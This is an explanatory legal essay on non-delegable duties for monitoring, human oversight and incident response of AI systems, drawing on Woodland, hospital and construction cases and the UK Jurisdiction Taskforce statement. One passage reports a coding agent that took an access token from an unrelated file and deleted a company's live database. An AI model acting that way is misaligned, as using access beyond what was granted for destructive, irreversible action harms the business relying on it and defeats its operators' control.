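# Non-delegable AI safety duties: monitoring, human oversight and incident response along the deployment chain

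## What a non-delegable duty is, and who is in the deployment chain

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty to make sure that whoever does a piece of work does it with care. A company under such a duty may hire a contractor to do the work, but if the contractor is careless and someone gets hurt, the company has broken its own duty, even if it chose a competent contractor. The idea grew out of nineteenth-century disputes between neighbouring landowners, and courts have since applied it to employers, schools and others. It is relevant to AI because a system usually reaches people through several companies, which settle by contract who monitors it, who can step in and who acts when something goes wrong.

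### A fall alarm in a care home

Suppose a care home installs an AI system in its bedrooms to detect when a resident falls at night. A *model developer* trained the underlying AI model, which can interpret video. An *application developer* built the fall alarm on that model and sells it by subscription. The care home is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It has too few night staff to check every alert, so it pays a contractor to run a remote monitoring centre, where operators look at the footage and ring the carer on duty. The resident is at the end of this *deployment chain* and has an agreement with the home, but has never heard of the other three organisations.

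Three safety jobs need doing. *Monitoring* means watching how the system performs in use to notice faults, misuse and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). In a care home with a fall-detection system, for example, someone might compare the alarms with the falls carers find, and see that the system has missed more falls since the home changed its night lights. *Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, correct, override or stop the system while it is running. An operator can overrule the software and send a carer to the room, or a manager can switch it off and go back to hourly rounds. *Incident response* means detecting, containing, reporting and remedying a harmful event. If a resident lies on the floor for four hours with a broken hip, someone has to find out why no alarm came, check whether other rooms have the same fault, tell the family and the authorities,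 and have the system repaired.

All four companies could do some part of this. They can agree by contract who does which part, but that contract may not settle who is answerable to the resident if the work goes badly.

### The contractor rule and Lord Blackburn's exception

At common law, a client is not normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence. Liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, generally depends on a person's own breach of duty. Lord Sumption's main judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) recognised one true exception, vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts have extended vicarious liability to relationships resembling employment, but never to genuinely independent contractors. Under the ordinary rule, then, a care home that chose its monitoring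 centre sensibly has met its duty, and the resident's claim is against the centre.

Dalton v Angus (1881) was a House of Lords case about a landowner whose contractor's works had removed the support of the neighbouring land. Lord Blackburn treated the contractor rule as settled since 1840. He then said that someone who has a legal duty when having a thing done cannot escape it by giving the job to a contractor. The landowner can bargain for an indemnity, a promise by the contractor to repay the loss, but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability to those injured".

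Two years later, in Hughes v Percival, a builder working in one house cut carelessly into a party wall and brought down part of the house next door as well. Lord Blackburn held the builder's client responsible. He said the client had a duty to see that the people doing the work used reasonable skill and care, but had not guaranteed that the neighbour's wall would come to no harm. A non-delegable duty still has this scope, which makes it stricter than ordinary negligence.

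### The swimming lesson

On 5 July 2000, ten-year-old Annie Woodland went with her class from Whitmore Junior School to a swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon, Essex. Swimming was part of the curriculum, and the lesson took place in school hours. Essex County Council, the education authority, did not employ the swimming teacher, Paula Burlinson, or the lifeguard, Deborah Maxwell. Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had engaged them both. Annie got into difficulties in the water and suffered a cardiac arrest and a serious brain injury.

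Her lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. A High Court judge struck the argument out and the Court of Appeal agreed with him by a majority. In October 2013 all five justices of the UK Supreme Court restored it. Lord Sumption put aside the older cases on highways and hazardous works, and found five features in the rest:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection. Prisoners and care-home residents are his further examples.
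2. A relationship that existed before the negligent act places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty, whether personally, through employees or through third parties.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the third party is exercising the defendant's custody or care of the claimant, with the control that goes with it.
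5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect.

The care home fits most of the five features easily. The resident depends on the home, lives in its care and has no say over who watches at night. If an operator at the monitoring centre ignores an alert, the negligence lies in the job that the home delegated. Control is doubtful, since an operator who sees the resident only on a screen exercises limited custody. The doubt is greater for the application developer. Its engineers may have written careless code a year before the resident moved in, and it is hard to describe them as exercising the home's care of anyone. The five features suit people who look after the claimant much better than companies that supply a product.

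A defendant must also have undertaken to *perform* the function, not merely to arrange for someone else to perform it. Lord Sumption approved Myton v Woods, in which an education authority was not liable for a negligent taxi firm that drove children to school, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. He gave the same explanation for a case in which the Ministry of Defence had arranged hospital treatment for soldiers' families but had not provided it. Lady Hale, agreeing, thought that a school would not be liable for a negligent zookeeper or ice-cream vendor on an outing. She thought it would not usually be liable for a bus driver either, though it might be if it had undertaken to provide the transport and had put the pupils in the driver's charge.

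This line gives companies a reason to describe themselves as arrangers, but a label in a contract probably would not be enough. The trial judge in the military case asked whether there was any sound basis for feeling that the Army itself provided the treatment. Under a similar test, a home that advertises round-the-clock care would struggle to show that it only arranged that care.

Lady Hale defended the result with three hypothetical ten-year-olds, each injured through carelessness in a school swimming lesson. Amelia goes to an expensive private school, which owes her a duty of care under a contract. Belinda's education authority employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's small state-funded school uses a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, only Clara would have no claim against her school, and Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see the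 sense in that. Both judges also pointed out that public authorities used to do this kind of work with their own staff, for whom they were vicariously liable. The ruling largely restored the legal protection that pupils had lost through outsourcing.

After the trial in early 2015, Mr Justice Blake found in the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Anor* (2015) that Annie had been in the water for at least 50 seconds and in difficulty for at least 30. Burlinson, who was a few feet away, insisted it was about 15 seconds in all. Lifeguards learned to scan their whole area in 10 seconds and to reach a swimmer within another 20, but Maxwell noticed nothing until someone alerted her. Both had failed to monitor the swimmers, which was their job. Blake found them negligent and the council therefore liable.

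Only Maxwell was insured for the accident, through a professional association. Burlinson had no cover, and Stopford's insurer decided in late 2014 that her policy did not cover her as a provider of swimming teachers. The council sought contribution from Maxwell, which is the right of a party held liable to recover a share from others responsible for the same damage. It asked for the full amount or, failing that, half. In the High Court of Justice's *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), Blake awarded it a third. He said Burlinson was primarily responsible, and the council should not pass its own responsibility on entirely to someone else "just because there is an insurance company standing behind them". The council had played no part in giving the lesson, but it could seek anything more only from an uninsured teacher. The indemnity Lord Blackburn described therefore protects the party that owes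 the duty only as far as the contractor can pay.

### Deliberate wrongs

Until recently, Australian courts did not extend non-delegable duties to intentional crimes. The High Court of Australia took that position in New South Wales v Lepore (2003), a case about a teacher's sexual assaults on pupils, and reversed it on 11 February 2026 in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). That case concerned a priest, Ronald Pickin, who sexually assaulted a thirteen-year-old boy in a presbytery in 1969. The trial judge had held the diocese vicariously liable, but the High Court's 2024 decision in Bird v DP ruled out that basis for liability, so the claim came to rest on a non-delegable duty. The claimant won by five judges to two, according to the law firm CBP (2026). Limits in a New South Wales statute reduced his damages from A$636,480 to A$335,960.

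Three of the majority judges, writing together, described the duty as one to ensure that any delegate takes reasonable care. A delegate is a person who performs a function covered by the duty on the duty-holder's behalf. The judges saw no reason to limit the duty to accidental harm, and cited a 1931 case in which a landowner was held liable for a contractor who had deliberately lit a fire on the landowner's property. Justice Edelman wrote that the consequence of this view extends to any legal entity that assumes responsibility for the care of another's person or property, when a third party intentionally does harm within the scope of that responsibility. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) reproduces the passage.

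This matters for the care home because human oversight lets strangers at the monitoring centre see into bedrooms and silence alarms. On the Australian view, the home could be liable if an operator did either maliciously, even if the home had vetted the centre carefully.

### Glanville Williams's objection

The legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked the doctrine in a 1956 article, *Liability for Independent Contractors*, complaining that judges declared certain duties non-delegable without saying why. He also argued on policy grounds that liability should rest with the person at fault, that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional insolvent contractor was too small a problem to justify such complicated rules.

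Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia replied to Williams's criticism in two judgments. In Commonwealth v Introvigne (1982), another school case, he said that the law had long put special duties on some people, such as occupiers of premises, for the safety of others. In Kondis v State Transport Authority (1984), he said the common element in these duties is that the duty-holder has undertaken the care, supervision or control of a person or property, or is so placed as to assume a particular responsibility for their safety, and the person affected might reasonably expect due care. Lord Sumption called Williams's criticism unfair because the reasons for the duties were clear enough from the facts of the old cases.

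That answer works well for schools, where parents must hand over their children and cannot inspect the arrangements, but less well for the doctrine as a whole. Lord Sumption himself conceded that English law has no single theory of when or why these duties arise, and that many decisions on hazardous work rest on arbitrary distinctions. He also worried about how "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule".

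Lady Hale replied to the policy point that large organisations now outsource to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance, and the trial that followed supported her view. In AI, the monitoring centre may have few assets, but the model developer may be vastly richer than the care home, which is the situation Williams had in mind. Wealth is therefore a poor guide to who should owe the duty. Mason's test depends on who undertook the resident's care, so its result does not change with the companies' wealth.

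### Why the AI system is not itself a delegate

The fall alarm is legally a tool, so the home has not delegated the watching by using it. Software cannot be a delegate because it is not a person or a company, able to owe duties and pay damages.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused a refund. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal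 found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure it was accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

This is a small decision that rests on ordinary negligence, so the tribunal did not need to find a non-delegable duty. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal did not discuss whether an outside company had built or maintained it, so the decision settles nothing about the deployment chain behind the website.

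California has put the same principle into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, and argue that other people or companies were at fault. A care home in California could therefore blame the company that made the alarm, but could not argue in its defence that the alarm caused the harm autonomously.

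Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, took a similar line at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He rejected talk of AI agents that "break loose" with desires of their own. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he said that the consequences belong to "the man who wielded the hammer". His remarks do not bind courts, and they do not carry over to every branch of law. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking law is poorly suited to break-ins by autonomous agents because it requires a person to gain access intentionally.

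*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its credentials, used an access token from an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent, and PocketOS set it to work where it could reach that token. Calling the agent a tool, like a hammer, rules out blaming the agent itself, but it doesn't settle how the three companies should share the responsibility.

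A non-delegable duty also does not protect the person harmed in every case. It is a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, so it is breached only if somebody was careless. If the alarm misses a fall although the home, the monitoring centre and both developers all took reasonable care, the home has not breached even this stricter duty.

### Four strengths of rule

Some rules keep a duty with one company much more firmly than others. Courts have no standard scale for this. The scale below is only for comparing rules from different fields and has no legal standing.

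| Strength | What the duty-holder may hand over | Who answers to the injured person | Who finally bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Careful choice is enough | The work and the responsibility for it | The contractor, unless the holder chose badly | The contractor |
| 2. Liable, but may recover | The work and, by indemnity or contribution, the cost | The holder, and usually the contractor too | Whoever the contract or the court makes pay, if they have the money |
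| 3. Liable, and may not recover | The work only | The holder | The holder |
| 4. Must do the work itself | Nothing | The holder | The holder |

The ordinary contractor rule is of the weakest kind, as is the duty of the education authority that only arranged a taxi. The duties in Dalton v Angus and Woodland are of the second strength. The name "non-delegable" is misleading here because it suggests that the holder must do the work in person. Lord Sumption said that the holder can usually delegate the work but keeps the duty. Justice Mason wrote in Introvigne that not even the performance could be delegated, yet he did not fault the Commonwealth of Australia for having New South Wales run its schools. He held that the Commonwealth remained liable when they were run carelessly.

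None of these cases prevents a duty-holder from passing on the cost. When Blake refused to give Essex a full indemnity, he was dividing a loss under a contribution statute and did not strike down any contract. A company has less money at stake in its contractor's carelessness if it holds a full indemnity from a party that can pay. A ban on recovery would restore that stake, but the contractor would then have less at stake in its own carelessness.

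If the law required the care home to do the work in person, its own staff would have to watch the screens. In Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English (1938), the House of Lords held that a mine owner could not pass on its duty to provide a safe system of working. But Lord Macmillan said that an owner without the technical knowledge to run the mine safely must act through someone who has it. A care home has nobody who could find a fault in a vision model, and it would watch over its residents less well if the law made it try. Its carers do know which residents get up at night, and they can go into the room.

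## Hospitals: patients treated by contractors and diagnosed with AI

Hospital managers have long been in the care home's position. English hospitals used to argue that they should not be liable for skilled staff whose work they could not supervise, because a board of governors cannot read an X-ray or set a bone. The courts rejected that argument first for employees and much later for contractors. Lawyers now apply the courts' reasoning to diagnostic software.

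### Accepting the patient

In Gold v Essex County Council (1942), a radiographer at a council hospital treated a patient negligently. The Court of Appeal held the council vicariously liable, even though nobody on the council could have supervised the work. Lord Greene went further than he needed to and said that a court should first work out what the hospital had undertaken to do for the patient, in a passage the UK Supreme Court later quoted in Woodland. A hospital that undertakes to treat someone is responsible for whoever provides the treatment, and it is no defence that the hospital could never have done the work itself.

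In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), hospital treatment for two stiff fingers left a man with four. The staff were employees, so two of the three judges treated the case as ordinary vicarious liability. Lord Justice Denning thought the hospital's contract with its surgeon did not matter, because the hospital had accepted the patient and had chosen and paid the people who treated him. If the patient had chosen and paid the surgeon himself, the hospital would not have been responsible for the surgeon's mistakes. Denning also excluded a contractor's "collateral or casual" negligence, so a hospital would be liable if a visiting surgeon operated negligently, but probably not if the surgeon hit a patient while driving in the car park.

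For sixty years, senior judges repeated this opinion with approval, but no English court needed it to decide a case. Lord Sumption adopted it in 2013 in a case about a school, though patients come first in his list of people owed such a duty.

### A birth in Germany and a sample from Amman

Two cases from the years before Woodland mark where the hospital's duty stops.

Until 1996 the Ministry of Defence ran its own hospitals for British forces in Germany. It then closed them and arranged for German hospitals to treat soldiers and their families. In June 1998 a soldier's wife gave birth in one of the German hospitals, and the obstetrician's negligence left the baby with permanent brain damage. The obstetrician's insurers admitted liability, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Proceedings brought in Germany*, but the family also wanted to hold the ministry responsible. Their barrister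 argued that the ministry had owed a non-delegable duty while it ran the hospitals, and that it could not escape that duty by handing the work to someone else.

The Court of Appeal disagreed in *A v Ministry of Defence; Re A (A Child)* (2004). Lord Phillips saw strong reasons for holding a hospital responsible for everyone who treats its patients, whether or not it employs them. But any duty the ministry had came from providing hospital care, and lasted only while it provided it. The judges asked the barrister whether the duty would survive if the ministry also closed its hospitals in England and left soldiers to use the NHS. He said it would, which made his argument hard to accept.

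So an organisation can avoid a non-delegable duty by ceasing to provide the service, but not by keeping the patient and sending part of the work elsewhere. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption said that the relevant control is over the claimant, rejecting Lord Phillips's further suggestion that the duty arises only where the defendant controls the place in which the injury happens. A hospital therefore can't avoid the duty on the ground that a diagnostic model runs on a supplier's servers.

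The second case, the High Court's *Farraj & Anor v King's Healthcare NHS Trust & Anor* (2008), concerned an unsent message. Hanan and Basem Farraj, a Jordanian couple, both carried the gene for beta thalassaemia major, a disabling blood disorder, and had one daughter with the disease. When Mrs Farraj became pregnant again in 1995, her obstetrician in Amman sent a tissue sample to King's College Hospital in London for genetic testing. It arrived unlabelled, bloodstained and very small. King's needed more cells to run the test, so it paid a private laboratory £80 to grow them.

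The laboratory normally also ran a chromosome test, which can reveal that a sample contains the mother's cells instead of the foetus's. This time King's asked only for the culture. At some point a laboratory worker wrote on the referral letter that the tissue was very poor, and put a question mark beside the name of the foetal tissue it was supposed to be. She did not tell King's about her doubts, and nobody at King's asked about the sample. The hospital tested the mother's DNA by mistake and wrote to Amman that it was a "pleasure to report" an unaffected pregnancy, but the baby, Abdullah, had the disease.

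The trial judge held the laboratory two-thirds liable and the hospital, King's, one-third, because King's should have asked about the sample. In 2009 the Court of Appeal removed the hospital's share. Law Gazette's *Blood disorders* reports that the judges found a clearly understood arrangement under which King's could assume a sample was satisfactory unless the laboratory said otherwise. They also refused to find a non-delegable duty, reasoning that testing a sample is significantly different from treating an admitted patient. Lord Sumption later approved the result because Mrs Farraj was never in the care of King's.

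The trial judge remarked that if one organisation had run both laboratories, as happened elsewhere in the country, nobody would have disputed that there had been a breach of duty. Because the work was outsourced, two sets of competent people could each say that the other should have spoken. Hospitals that buy AI tools often depend on a similar understanding, that the supplier will get in touch if the model starts to go wrong. Farraj suggests that relying on the supplier in this way may be a good defence to ordinary negligence, but it is a poor way to find out about faults, because a supplier that reports nothing may not have checked.

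### Emergency rooms in Alaska and South Carolina

American hospitals commonly staff their emergency rooms with doctors who are independent contractors. In May 1981, sixteen-year-old Brett Jackson fell from a cliff and was flown to Fairbanks Memorial Hospital, where a contractor, Dr John Power, examined him. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the hospital had a non-delegable duty to provide careful treatment by physicians in its emergency room. The court later recalled in *Fletcher v. South Peninsula Hospital* that it had reached this decision partly because the law already required the hospital to have emergency doctors available around the clock.

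Few other courts adopted this rule. In a later case brought by a patient named Ward, the Alaska Supreme Court said Alaska was the only state with it. Courts elsewhere used apparent agency, which makes a hospital liable if it lets patients believe that a doctor works for it. Then in June 2000 the South Carolina Supreme Court found a conditional non-delegable duty in a case about two emergency patients whose doctors came from a separate staffing company. According to Horty Springer's *Simmons v. Tuomey Regional Medical Center*, the duty applies only if the hospital offered its services to the public, the patient came to the hospital rather than to a particular doctor, and a reasonable person in the patient's place would have thought the doctor was an employee. The court soon sent a claim about a neonatal unit back for reconsideration under that ruling, so the duty may extend beyond the emergency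 room.

South Carolina's last condition brings its rule close to apparent agency, and lets hospitals avoid liability by putting up a sign saying that an outside company analyses the scans. Such a sign should matter much less in English law, where the duty depends on what the hospital undertook to do. The English approach seems better for AI, because most patients don't know which company's software has read their scan, and a patient who did know could hardly ask for a different one.

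Alaska's hospitals lobbied the legislature for a bill to reverse Jackson. In support of the bill, the Health Association of Alaska (1988) reported that liability costs for the state's health facilities had risen 71%, from $3,147,000 in 1986 to $5,377,000 in 1988. This increase is weak evidence of what the ruling cost, because the court did not decide Jackson until October 1987 and the figures cover every kind of liability claim.

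Alaska eventually enacted a compromise. Under the Alaska Statutes' *Civil liability of hospitals for certain physicians* (2019), a hospital is not liable for a contractor's mistakes in the emergency room if the hospital gives notice that the doctor is a contractor and the doctor carries the required insurance. The hospital must still take care in granting doctors permission to practise there, review that permission regularly, and restrict or revoke it where appropriate. Hospitals can thus contract out of liability for the treatment, but they must still monitor the contractor. The notice requirement is the weak part, because an unconscious patient cannot read the notice.

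### The Taskforce's faulty diagnostic tool

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Fountain Court Chambers, in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), describes the Taskforce as a Ministry of Justice-backed initiative to clarify how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs it. The statement covers only unintended harm. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

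The consultation draft did not cover non-delegable duties. The drafters added them to the final version, with an example. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the example, in which an NHS Trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer and uses it on patients. The tool is defective and a patient is harmed. According to the Taskforce, the Trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect is the developer's fault.

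Because software is not a legal person, the Trust cannot be vicariously liable for the tool, only for a doctor who misuses it. The non-delegable duty matters when the staff have done nothing wrong. Diagnosis is integral to the healthcare that the Trust has undertaken to provide, so the Trust is liable for careless diagnostic work even if it outsourced that work. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce's view is that the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

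The Trust can then try to recover the money from the developer, perhaps through an indemnity in their contract. Otherwise it can use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, under which a court divides the loss according to what is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility for the damage. Suppose a missed tumour leads to damages of £600,000 and the court puts three-quarters of the responsibility on the developer. The patient collects the full £600,000 from the Trust, which then recovers £450,000 from the developer, or nothing if the developer has gone out of business.

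Under the statute, the Trust can claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the patient for the same damage, so it has to show that the developer broke a duty of its own. The Taskforce thinks that the developer of a narrow tool, such as one for reading scans, may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot, and harmful. It thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe patients a duty for uses it could not foresee. A Trust whose supplier built its tool on such a model may therefore be able to recover from the supplier but not from the model's much richer developer.

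A court might not accept the Taskforce's example in full, because Woodland's features fit suppliers of products poorly. A company that receives scans overnight and returns reports looks like a delegate, but one that sold the Trust a software licence two years ago looks more like a scalpel manufacturer.

In Davie v New Merton Board Mills (1959), a fitter lost the sight of an eye when a metal tool splintered. The manufacturer had hardened the tool negligently, but the fitter's employer had bought it from a reputable supplier and could not have seen the fault. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the manufacturer's negligence, even though employers already owed their workers a non-delegable duty of care. Parliament reversed the result in the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which treats a defect caused by a third party's fault as the employer's own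 negligence. The Act protects only employees. A patient would have no equivalent statute to rely on if a court treated an AI diagnostic tool as equipment rather than a delegated service.

The Taskforce reasonably answers that a diagnostic tool, unlike a scalpel, does part of the clinician's work itself. This argument is more convincing for a system that clears normal scans on its own than for one that circles a shadow and leaves the radiologist to decide.

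Farraj raises a different difficulty because it was also about diagnostic work. It is consistent with the Taskforce's example if the duty depends on whose patient the person is. On that reading, a Trust that has admitted a woman with chest pain cannot pass responsibility for her scan to a supplier, whereas one that only analyses scans for a clinic abroad is in the position of King's. A patient whose family doctor sends her to the hospital only for a scan falls between these cases, and neither Farraj nor the Taskforce's example clearly covers her. Trusts already outsource the reading of images, and Conventus Law's *New world order* expects them to be inclined to direct claims to the supplier, who may in turn direct them to the developer. It suggests that close analysis of the facts may settle the matter, for instance whether the Trust's own staff double-checked the reports.

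### When the tool is wrong and nobody was careless

As with the care home's fall alarm, a Trust is liable for its AI's mistake only if somebody was careless. If that was someone else, the Trust's own care is no defence. Some of the commentary on the Taskforce's example wrongly suggests that a Trust must pay whenever its AI makes a mistake.

In a hypothetical case, a tool finds 95 of every 100 tumours on chest scans. The developer tested it properly and published that figure. The Trust checked it on its own patients and trained its radiologists, who use it as instructed. If one of the tumours it misses is so faint that a competent radiologist would miss it too, the patient may die of a cancer that was visible, in some sense, on the scan, yet she has no claim in negligence against anyone. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) calls this the more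 difficult scenario and predicts that such patients will look beyond the clinician to the companies that developed or supplied the tool.

Patients harmed by a diagnostic AI tool may have little recourse against its producer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical object. AI inside a scanner might fall within the Act, while the same model sold as an online service probably does not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether to change this. Even under the Act, the patient would have to show that the tool was defective, and a 5% miss rate that everyone knew about may not be a defect.

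Proof is a further obstacle, and it probably affects more patients than the pure case does. Somebody may well have been careless, for example by training the model on scans from only one make of machine, but the patient has to prove it. If the Trust or the developer failed to keep the records it should have, courts can read the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere notes that the Taskforce expects courts to do this in AI cases. This gives both companies a reason to log the tool's inputs and outputs, which anyone monitoring the tool would also need.

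*AI new frontiers in clinical negligence*, published in *Counsel*, raises the possibility that Parliament could make healthcare providers strictly liable for harm from medical AI, since patients can rarely find out how the error arose. Patients would then not have to prove fault. But strict liability would also treat two patients with the same missed tumour differently, depending on whether software or a careful human missed it, and it would give hospitals a reason to avoid tools that make fewer mistakes than their staff. The case for it is strongest where the AI works alone and there is no clinician's judgment for a court to examine. Where a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a court can still apply ordinary negligence law to the radiologist's judgment.

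### What happened when English hospitals outsourced

Liability rules matter less if contractors do the work just as well. The best-known English evidence suggests that sometimes they do not.

*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared English hospital Trusts that employed their own cleaners with Trusts that used contractors, using data on 126 Trusts from 2010 to 2014. Trusts that used contractors had more infections per bed-day with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. They also had fewer cleaners per bed, patients who rated the wards as dirtier, and staff who reported worse access to handwashing facilities. They spent less on cleaning, but that saving leaves out the cost of treating the extra infections.

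The title claims more than this design can prove, because Trusts were not randomly assigned to outsource. A Trust that is short of money might hire a cheap contractor and also have crowded wards and old buildings, either of which could spread MRSA. The staffing figures make the causal story more believable, because they show how outsourcing could lead to infections. They also suggest that the problem may have been how little cleaning the Trusts paid for, in which case an in-house service on the same budget might have done no better.

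In *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates in England, 2013–20*, Goodair and Reeves (2022) used the spending records of 173 clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then bought NHS care, to calculate the share that went to for-profit companies. They compared this share with each area's rate of deaths that timely treatment should prevent. A rise of one percentage point in for-profit outsourcing was associated with a 0.38% rise in such deaths the following year. They associated the growth in outsourcing over the whole period with 557 additional deaths (95% confidence interval 153 to 961).

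This design is stronger because it compares each area with itself over time, which cancels out lasting differences such as poverty. It accounts less well for differences that change over time. If a local hospital started to struggle, commissioners might have sent more patients to private companies because waiting lists were growing, and the deaths would then reflect the hospital's problems. The data also do not show whether the people who died had been treated by a private company.

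Neither study compares liability rules, so neither shows whether a non-delegable duty makes outsourced care safer. They do give a reason for someone at the hospital to keep checking after the contract is signed. A decline in a model's accuracy is harder to notice than dirt on a ward, because the screen looks the same when the model starts missing one tumour in ten instead of one in twenty.

### Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

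A supplier's accuracy figures may not hold in another hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a system made by the medical-records company Epic to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the system scored 0.63 for how well it ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold studied, the system missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

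That is one model at one hospital, and the version is now old. But the staff had to learn this by comparing the alerts with what happened to their own patients, because they could not have learned it from the brochure.

Many hospitals do not make that comparison. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a 2023 national survey, that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthy profit margins, belonged to a larger group or built their own models.

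The results of the next survey round look better. The US government's health-technology office reported in 2025 that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that about four in five of those evaluated it for accuracy. Small, rural and independent hospitals still lagged behind. Some of the improvement may be real, but both rounds rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer "yes" whether it compared the AI's predictions with patients' outcomes every month or checked them only once before launch.

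### Hospitals too small to check

A rural hospital with forty beds may have one person looking after all its computers. A non-delegable duty to monitor a sepsis model would not give that person the statistical skills to do it. If the duty is too demanding, the hospital may give up a useful tool, or sign a form each year saying it has done the checks without doing them properly.

The law lets the hospital hire someone to do the checking, which is also the practical solution for a small hospital, because it has too few patients as well as too little skill to do it alone. Suppose a model that used to catch 80% of sepsis cases now catches 60%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing a real drop), a hospital needs roughly 36 cases to detect the change. That takes a year at three cases a month, but about eleven days at a hundred cases a month. Training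 staff doesn't increase the number of cases, so small hospitals have to pool their results or rely on somebody who sees many hospitals at once.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects the outputs of AI imaging tools from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, issued voluntary guidance. They advise hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether it can be checked on a sample of local patients, and to scale later monitoring to the tool's risk. A small hospital could reasonably spend most of its monitoring effort on a sepsis alarm and very little on appointment-scheduling software.

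Suppliers can run many of these checks more cheaply than anyone else, but they have a commercial reason not to find problems. A shared registry has less of this conflict of interest but can miss a fault at a single site. If one hospital changes its blood-testing machine and the model makes errors on the new results, the model's average performance across two hundred hospitals will barely change.

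Someone at that hospital has to know that the machine has changed and tell whoever does the monitoring. Nurses also need somewhere to report a patient who became septic without an alert, and a named person must be able to switch the tool off. None of this requires a data scientist. Alaska still requires something similar of a hospital that has shed liability for its emergency doctors. The hospital must regularly review the contractor's permission to practise and withdraw it when necessary.

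## Construction: owners and builders who answer for subcontractors

Building a block of flats may involve dozens of subcontractors, while a hospital that outsources its scans usually deals with one or two suppliers. Most of the subcontractors leave before anyone moves in, and the buyers did not choose any of them. If the roof leaks, each company can blame the others.

### Five other companies and bodies to blame

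In *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* (2024), decided by the High Court of Australia, the owners of an apartment building in North Sydney sued two companies over alleged defects. Madarina had owned and developed the land, and Pafburn had constructed the building. The owners said that Pafburn held all of Madarina's shares and that Antonios Obeid ran both companies. The companies replied that any defects were also the fault of the waterproofing subcontractor, the cladding supplier, the architect, the private certifier who approved the work, and the local council. They asked the court to limit their liability to their own share of the blame.

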